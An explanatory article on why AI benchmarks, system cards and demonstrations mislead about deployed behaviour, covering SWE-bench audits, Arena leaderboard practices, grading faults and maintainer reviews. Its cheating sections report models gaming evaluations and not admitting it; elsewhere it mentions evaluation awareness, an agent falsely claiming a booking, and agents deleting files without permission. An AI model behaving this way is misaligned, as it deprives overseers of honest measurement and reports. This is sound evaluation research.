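# Why AI benchmarks, system cards and demonstrations fail to predict deployed behaviour

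## What do benchmarks, system cards and demonstrations measure?

AI evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence system to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Most of the systems tested are general-purpose. They are built around a model that has learned from very large amounts of text, code and images, and that can write, answer questions or operate other software. Engineers do not program the model's abilities line by line, so they learn much of what it can do, and much of what goes wrong with it, by trying it out.

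Most people who rely on AI never test it themselves. They read a benchmark score in a launch announcement or the safety document that the developer publishes with the model, or they watch a video of the system doing something impressive. All of this evidence comes from conditions that somebody arranged, which differ from those of ordinary use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a system's performance in tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which draws on research from before December 2025. Its chapter on capabilities describes the gap more narrowly, saying that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. The broader definition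 is more useful because tests can also miss abilities that a system has, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### One software fault, seen through each kind of evidence

A company might want an AI to repair a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, works through a task of this kind.

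A model alone only turns an input into an output. To repair the login system, it needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and retries. Here the scaffold lets the model open the system's files, edit them and run tests. Many sources call a scaffold a harness, but Anthropic's guide also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs the tests and adds up the scores. An agent is a model that uses a scaffold to take a series of actions towards a goal, so anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together.

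A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the repair worked. In Anthropic's example, the main grader is a pair of small programs that try to log in with an empty password and with a missing one, and the login page must reject both. A second model can grade the code's quality against written criteria, and another check looks for the blocked attempt in the security log. The agent's own closing message is poor evidence because, as Anthropic points out, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

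A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as several hundred software faults to repair, with a fixed scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for software repair, takes its tasks from problem reports in popular Python projects. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. The score is an average that measures how often the system succeeded on the tasks the benchmark's makers chose.

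That average also has to be interpreted carefully, because an agent may repair a fault on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts and about a 98% chance of succeeding on at least one. The 98% is relevant to somebody who can discard bad repairs, but a company that puts the agent in front of customers needs it to succeed consistently, so the 42% is more relevant there.

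Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolding and computing budget. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model. After its release, people discovered that prompting it to work through intermediate steps markedly improved its results on many tasks, even though the model had not changed. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or from poor elicitation, which is one reason it is so hard to prove that a system *cannot* do something.

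A system card (a term that overlaps with "model card") is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. For the fault-fixing agent, it might report how often the model refused to write malicious software, or how often it deleted files without permission in staged situations. The developer chooses which results to publish, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers don't disclose much of what they know from internal evaluations. A system card therefore reports what happened in selected safety tests, with the prompts and safeguards then in place, but doesn't measure how often users will encounter the same behaviour.

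A demonstration shows a system at work, live or on film, and establishes that something happened at least once. That can be valuable evidence, since one real repair of a very hard fault refutes the claim that no AI can repair it. But a demonstration doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Suppose an agent repairs a certain fault on 5% of attempts. In fifty independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and viewers who see only a film of that success cannot distinguish the agent from one that succeeds every time.

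All of this evidence is meant to inform decisions about deployment, which means the use of a system by its actual users, on their tasks and with their tools. For the company, deployment begins when its engineers give the agent faults from their own work.

### Five things that can differ between test and use

The most obvious difference is in the *tasks*. A benchmark fault comes with a description and tests that fail until somebody fixes it. At the company, the fault may arrive as a customer's complaint that logging in "feels odd", and its cause may be in code that another team owns. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever is easy to get, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation.

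Benchmarks and deployment also differ in their *standard of success*. The benchmark's grader checks only whether the tests pass, while the company's reviewer also wants code that colleagues can read and that does not slow down the login page. The mismatch can also lower a system's score. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although the result was better for the customer than the answer the grader expected.

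Evaluators may test a different system from the one that people use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), separates the model from the finished product, which adds company documents, filters, tools and memory. A model that ranks high on a leaderboard may still fail in such a product. The institute advises testers to access the system as its users do and to reproduce its tools, filters and record of earlier conversations. This is a large job for agents, and the same model can score quite differently in two scaffolds. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, left agent tests out of its best-practice document partly because designing the scaffold and setting up the isolated test environment raise separate questions.

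The people involved also differ between tests and deployment. Before a test begins, specialists may choose the task, install the software and write careful instructions, and this preparation contributes to the result. In deployment, a hurried engineer may type one vague line, then correct a failing repair or approve a bad one. Bengio and colleagues review evidence that a model's accuracy when it works alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together.

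Lastly, the *model's own behaviour* can change during a test. Models' recognition that they are being tested, called evaluation awareness, became more common during 2025, according to the same source. An agent that leaves the security log alone during a test might not do so once deployed.

### Construct validity and external validity

Two terms from the theory of measurement help to sort out what each of these differences does to a score.

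Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity, such as skill at repairing software, that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. Construct validity goes back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 proposed judging a test partly by its relations to other tests. For example, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If they do not, there is little reason to think that the two benchmarks measure anything specifically mathematical.

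Construct validity depends partly on the standard of success. A patch that locks every user out of the company's website would pass both of the login tests described above, because it rejects empty passwords along with all the others, but it would not be a skilled repair. This is why SWE-bench Verified also checks that a repair breaks nothing else. Badly chosen tasks also weaken construct validity. A multiple-choice question may have a shortcut to the answer. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, lets a model recall a repair that it should have had to work out. And if a model holds back during a test, its score understates its ability.

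*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found gaps in construct validity throughout the field. Repeating a test does not fix these gaps, because a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for tasks, users and conditions other than those in the test. It depends mostly on how the system, the people and the tasks in the test differ from those in deployment. A benchmark that accurately measures skill at repairing well-described faults would have good construct validity, but poor external validity for a company whose faults are badly described. External validity also suffers if the model behaves differently outside the test.

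Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a buyer who compared only the scores would have seen no reason to prefer either.

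*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) observes that machine-learning researchers have also begun to use "external validity" for agreement between two independently built benchmarks of the same ability, which psychologists call concurrent validity. This agreement is worth checking, but two benchmarks made only of well-described faults can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the company.

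### How the mix of tasks changes the success rate

Part of the gap between test and use is plain arithmetic. Sort the tasks into types. Then:

deployed success rate = the sum, over all task types, of (share of use × success on that type)

A hypothetical system succeeds on 80% of tidy tasks, where the fault has a clear description and a ready test, and on 20% of messy ones.

| | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of actual use |
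|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy tasks | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Messy tasks | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| **Overall success** | | **74%** | **38%** |

The benchmark score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, while the rate in use is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. The system is the same in both columns, and there were no grading errors or cheating. If the mixes were swapped, so that the benchmark was mostly messy and use was mostly tidy, the score would understate the deployed rate by the same 36 points.

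This correction requires the success rate for each type of task, not just the headline score. With the same two mixes, a benchmark score of 74% is compatible with any deployed rate from about 25% (if the system fails every messy task) to about 91% (if it succeeds on all of them). Results for single tasks narrow that range, and statistical methods can extract more information from them. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, has fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate, among other things, how difficult each item was. Reporting habits are less settled. When NIST asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

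Reweighting also assumes that the success rate on each type of task stays the same after deployment. Chan separates two things one must know: which conditions the model will meet, and how its behaviour under those conditions will differ from its behaviour in the test. If the company's scaffold lacks a tool that the testers supplied, success on messy tasks might fall from 20% to 10%, and the deployed rate from 38% to 31%. Somebody has to test the company's version to find that drop, because adjusting the shares would not reveal it.

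The same sum gives the prevalence of a harmful behaviour, meaning how often it occurs in ordinary use, if the rate of the behaviour replaces the success rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer reports in a system card that its agent deleted files without permission in 5% of situations designed to provoke it, and that one real task in 1,000 resembles those situations. Those tasks account for 5 deletions per 100,000 tasks. If the agent also deletes files without permission in 0.01% of all other tasks, those add about 10 more, so about two-thirds of the deletions happen in situations unlike the ones the developer tested. A tester would have to run about 10,000 of these other tasks to expect to see one such deletion.

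## Can a benchmark score be trusted on its own terms?

The worked example above took its benchmark score of 74% as correct and dealt with how well that score would carry over to a company's own faults. But a score can also misstate how well a system does on the benchmark's own tasks. The system may have seen the answers in training, or it may get round a task without solving it. The grader may fail good work or pass bad work. Somebody may also run the test many times and publish only the best result.

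### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark described earlier, began as an attempt to fix bad grading. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the original SWE-bench of 2023 graded each repair to a Python project with tests that the project's own programmers had written. Some of those tests failed correct repairs, and some of the problem reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and published the 500 that passed in August 2024. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in launch announcements.

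By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not consistently solved in 64 independent runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems.

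That figure applies only to the 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that a strong model found hardest. Bad tests should be concentrated there, because a test that rejects correct work makes a problem look hard. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems, where a test that accepts bad repairs would be more likely to go unnoticed. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, cites an earlier estimate of 5–10% errors and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

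A test can reject a correct repair because its author wrote it to check one particular repair. In one of OpenAI's examples, users wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The programmer who originally solved this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the problem report never mentions it. A model that names its helper anything else fails before the tests check whether the tool reads type hints. Of the audited problems, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow in this way. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate faults, and the tests covered all three, but the model saw a description of only one.

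The 82 flawed problems would cap scores at about 84% if they were impossible, but a model with prior knowledge of the answers could solve them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of the software.

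To see how far this contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. Other models labelled the replies and checked that the questions hadn't given away too much. All three models could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's ID. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. Contamination also makes the faulty tests more damaging, because when a test depends on an unstated detail, a model that remembers the original repair passes while a more skilful model that has never seen it fails.

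On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, instead. It retracted that recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working under a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%).

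The faults in SWE-bench Pro distort scores in both directions. Some tests reject correct work, as before, but others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered answers. (Whether a repair that passes a sound test is good enough to use is a separate matter.)

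OpenAI is not a neutral judge of tests that its own models fail, but it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can compare with the public code, and its second audit contradicted the company's own advice.

### When the system gets round the task

A grader can also work as designed and still pass a system that cheated. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, encountered this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

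METR then had to decide how to count those runs, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. The middle interval is so wide because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The standard method, which counts every cheating run as a failure, can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged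 that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The problem extends beyond GPT-5.6 Sol. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The models did not reliably admit to it when asked. The institute reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability score, so an attempt to cheat need not inflate the result. A score published without such a review deserves less trust.

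### Who chooses which result to publish

Even with perfect grading, a score is misleading if a developer can take the test repeatedly and show only the best result. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena (now called Arena). Visitors type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

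In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models with a high Arena rating for one of them, Maverick. Voters had seen a different version from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the version voters saw was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change its policies.

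Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena let developers test variants anonymously and did not require them to publish every score. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) received less than 30% between them. The data is useful for training. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper acknowledges that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

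LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It also disputed the paper's evidence that identical models had received different ratings. The two ratings, 1069 and 1054, had margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, so the 15-point gap was within the margin of error.

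LMArena was right about the noise, but noise is why picking the highest-rated variant inflates the score. If a margin of ±27 points is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 14 points. If ten equally good variants each have an independent error of that size, the highest rating will on average be about 21 points (1.54 standard errors) too high through luck alone.

Arena has changed several of its rules since. Its policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that gets an early listing for a model to confirm in writing that it is identical to the version it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. A rating based on votes from before release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for after finding that 205 of 243 models had disappeared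 from the leaderboard without notice. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes of method, such as a correction in May 2026 for a bias towards whichever model appeared on the left.

Two of the paper's main demands remain unmet. Developers can still test multiple variants in private, as LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* already allowed, and they don't have to publish the losing scores. The new votes correct for luck, because if a variant scored well by chance, its score will drop. But private testing also lets a developer find out which variant Arena's voters like best and release that one, and the new votes can't undo that advantage.

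A company can also release a different model under the same name as the one that earned a score. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, and the ARC Prize Foundation measured it at 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's benchmark of visual puzzles, with limited computing power and 87.5% with much more. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and the foundation measured it at 53% on its medium setting. OpenAI had also claimed more than 25% for the preview on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. Differences in computing power, scaffold and problem set may explain part of the FrontierMath gap, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI's claim was false. Still, customers who chose o3 in April could not get the December result.

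Leaving out tasks usually matters less. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of "infrastructure challenges". A score of 74.9% on 477 problems could correspond to anything from 71.5% to 76.1% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved. In practice the effect can be tiny. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its computers, and calculates that the same exclusion would move GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Exclusions matter most when two leading models are a point apart and their developers left out different problems.

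### Grading a customer-service agent

Customer-service benchmarks show how hard grading gets when the result is a changed database instead of code. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order, and the agent being tested looks up and changes records. The grader compares the final database with the one a reference solution would have produced and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

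Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's grading function runs the reference solution in the same database the agent used and never restores it. The function still returns the correct verdict, and τ-bench's own software is unaffected because it doesn't read the database again. Chen's test software did read it again, to score each conversation after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that ended the conversation without changing anything would have passed the database check.

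Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 conversations on a clean database, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay seems reliable, since it reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly. The 29-point error applies to Chen's set-up, not to published τ-bench scores, but anyone who connects the benchmark to their own software could make the same mistake and see only excellent results.

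Businesses have no reference solutions for conversations with real customers, so many use a language model to read each conversation and judge whether it went well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared such a judge with the standard database check on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the database check in only 56.2% of cases.

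The disagreements include serious errors. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed 10 or all 11, depending on what it was given to read, perhaps because a conversation seems pleasant when the customer gets what they want. A stronger judge passed six. When it was also given the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that were correct. A simple rule that checked whether a change was expected and whether one had happened also caught all 11, but it used the benchmark's answer key, which a business does not have.

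The database check can also miss policy violations. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the airline tasks, in which 8–17% of the changes agents made broke policy even though the final database was right.

### Can rankings survive when scores do not?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks much of this matters less than it seems to. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that people have focused on accuracy figures when they should have looked at how models rank. Accuracy figures from one dataset do not carry over even to similar datasets, but the ranking of the models often does.

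His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. The models that did best on ImageNet, the field's central benchmark in the 2010s, also did best on many other datasets. Researchers then built ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset similar to ImageNet in size but little else. When they retrained the main models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. Treat each measured score as the true score plus an error. Then, for two systems A and B:

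measured gap = true gap + (error for A − error for B)

If a grader wrongly takes ten points from every system, all the scores change but the ranking stays the same. Two systems swap places only if the grader's errors favour the weaker one by more than the true gap between them.

Some recent language-model benchmarks fit this pattern well. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests nine models on real requests from scientists, used three language models as judges. Their rankings agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.955 where 1 is perfect agreement, but they disagreed on how good the models were. Two judges gave two models an average above 8, and the third gave no model an average that high. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that 24 entries ranked in almost the same order on new tasks as on the public ones. The rank correlation was 0.88, which means that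 about 94% of pairs kept their order. However, the benchmark's makers supplied both sets of tasks, so this is a mild test. Judges can also agree on an order because they share a bias, and Im's very consistent judge is a reminder that agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

The condition fails in Chen's results. The grading fault added 33.6 points to the score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but only 24.5 to that of Qwen3.7-Plus. The faulty scores put DeepSeek first, 0.3 points ahead of Qwen in second. After correction, Qwen was 8.8 points ahead of DeepSeek, which fell to third of four. With only 30 tasks, the results are weak evidence about which model is better, but they show that a grading fault can inflate some models' scores more than others.

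Cheating and contamination are even less likely to affect all systems equally. The UK AISI found that the rate of attempted cheating varied between models and did not follow their capability. Hardt himself accepts that contamination may let a model outrank a better one because it has seen more material like the test. His remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs no separate training data. Models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks had differed when the models were tested directly, but became much more alike after the practice. This supports Hardt's diagnosis and implies that public leaderboards, which rank models without giving them the same practice, partly measure how much practice each model has already had.

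Benchmarks that sound interchangeable can also rank the same submissions differently. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test how well coding agents make software run faster, and eight submissions appear on both leaderboards. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the two leaderboards disagree about which submission is better in 9 of the 28 possible pairs, compared with about 14 for two unrelated rankings. One submission moved five places. Different scoring rules explained only part of the mismatch. Hardt also points out that when a benchmark averages over many kinds of task, adding weak models can change the order of the strong ones.

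So his argument holds best for a large gap between systems given the same test under the same conditions, with no sign that one of them cheated or was trained more for the test. Many published gaps are small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, calculated confidence intervals for 39 models and found that only 15.8% of adjacent pairs in its overall ranking had non-overlapping intervals. On its question-answering task, 15 other models were statistically indistinguishable from the top model.

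## If an AI passes the test, is its work usable?

Even a correct ranking of AI systems doesn't show whether the best one does work that anyone would accept. Open-source software offers a way to find out, because the programmers who look after a project, called its maintainers, already read each proposed change (a patch) and decide whether to merge it into the official code. Like the company's reviewer in the login example, they want code that works and is readable, and they also expect it to follow the project's conventions.

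### What maintainers accept

In March 2026 METR published a study that compared maintainers' decisions with the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The automated tests had been passed by 265 of the patches. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would for a real review, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

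A strict or inconsistent reviewer can make any author look bad, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged. They accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rest were near misses, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. METR used the 68% to correct for this noise:

corrected acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate ÷ 68%

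If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is therefore 50%. This means they accept its patches half as often as patches that are known to have been good enough.

After this correction, the models' scores on the automated tests were still about 24 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was about 35 points. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

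The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. Sampling error alone means the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could be corrected to anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But the raw acceptance rates were only a third to a half of the test scores, so even dividing them by 55% would still leave them lower.

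Two other design choices favoured the AI. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches. However, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the AI patches look worse by comparison. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests, although OpenAI's audit found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs. When maintainers looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, they found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on one issue.

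### Why they turned patches down

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests without properly fixing the fault, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not meet the project's standards.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests and still didn't do the job. The acceptance rate barely changed with Claude Opus 4. Many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them, but maintainers rejected them over code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. So a benchmark score can rise for a while with little increase in usable work, and usable work can then increase while the score rises more slowly.

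METR also asked whether the gap is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence that acceptance is rising more slowly weak, and even that seems to overstate its strength.

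METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, shows that a patch can pass tests and still not be ready to merge. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests (with a margin of 19 points either way). METR staff reviewed 15 patches in detail and judged none of them ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems.

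Each of these faults is easy to fix, but a patch can be merged only when none of them remains, and all 15 had at least three. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, though this is a rough guess by people who had not written the original code. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do these tasks from scratch, so a patch can be unusable as it stands and still contain most of the work. The productivity trials in the next section address whether developers actually save time this way.

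The two studies are not directly comparable. The human patches changed more than 500 lines on average in the earlier study and about 17 in the later one, and the earlier reviewers counted missing tests as a fault. In both studies, the agent had one attempt and no review comments to respond to, whereas a human programmer usually gets a review and tries again, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The newest model in either study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025.

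### Office work with and without the facts supplied

No test suite exists for a legal memo or a company valuation, so benchmarks of office work rely on experts, or on lists of criteria that experts write. The best known is GDPval, which covers 44 occupations and which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). The accompanying paper, *GDPval* (2025), explains that OpenAI built the benchmark because testing models directly could show their economic relevance sooner than statistics on adoption and productivity do.

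A GDPval task consists of a prompt, some context and a set of reference files. Professionals compare the model's output with an experienced person's, but they are not asked whether they would send either to a client. *GDPVAL* (amaarora, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win rate at launch, 47.6%. That is nearly even with the human work, but it is a relative measure. A model's report can beat a poor human one and still need rewriting, or lose to an excellent one and still be usable.

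The prompt matters too, because somebody has already decided which facts and files the task requires. In an office, deciding that is often a large part of the job. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that sells a newsletter on chips and AI, built a rival benchmark around this objection. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) launched it in early November with tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering. One finance task concerns a fund buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. According to Under30CEO, a business site, the agent has to search about 2,000 files for the facts it needs. The default time limit is eight hours.

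SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners. Each field counts equally towards the overall score, which is an average over three attempts, according to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*. Tasks in some fields can earn partial marks, while those in others, including finance and law, are marked all or nothing.

| Model | GDPx score, early November 2026 | GDPx score, 26 November 2026 |
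|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not yet released | 19.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | not stated |

The later figures, from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), do not mean that AI can do 12% or 19% of professional work. The scores are low partly because SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the best models to earn the most money, left out government, real estate and insurance, and wanted tasks that current models usually fail. Safety filters lower the scores further by sometimes blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). The partners also have a commercial interest in showing that models still have much to learn, since they sell training data to AI companies, according to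 Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report.

The whole difference between GDPval and GDPx can't be attributed to the search for facts, because the tasks, graders and difficulty also differ. An experiment could isolate the effect of the search by giving agents the same task twice, once with the relevant facts in the prompt and once with those facts left in the files for them to find.

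*AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem using ordinary requests. In some of its 437 tasks, the agent has to find a suitable tool or clean a messy dataset before analysing it. In others, the request contains a mistake, such as a misremembered plot detail from a Japanese cartoon the user wants to identify. GPT-5, the best of the 15 models tested, averaged about 46%. That score is out of date, as GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but few benchmarks include the kinds of mistakes people often make in their requests.

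### How much of the work has to be right?

GPT-6 Astra scored zero on GDPx's finance tasks. Tamindir reports that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero. In the same month, *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra met 57.6% of the criteria on another set of finance tasks, the best result of 22 configurations, although the top four were statistically tied. These 21 tasks are also large. They take a professional 27.1 hours on average and come with 19 files each.

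The two benchmarks differ in their scoring rules as well as their tasks. DeepFinance gives credit for every criterion that the work meets, while GDPx gives none unless a finance task is completely right. A typical DeepFinance task has 84 criteria, so a score of 57.6% means that the work meets about 48 and misses 36. How serious that is depends on which criteria it misses. Sonwalkar found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs, or find evidence that should change the decision and then don't act on it. A valuation with such a mistake could meet most of its criteria and still lead a fund to overpay.

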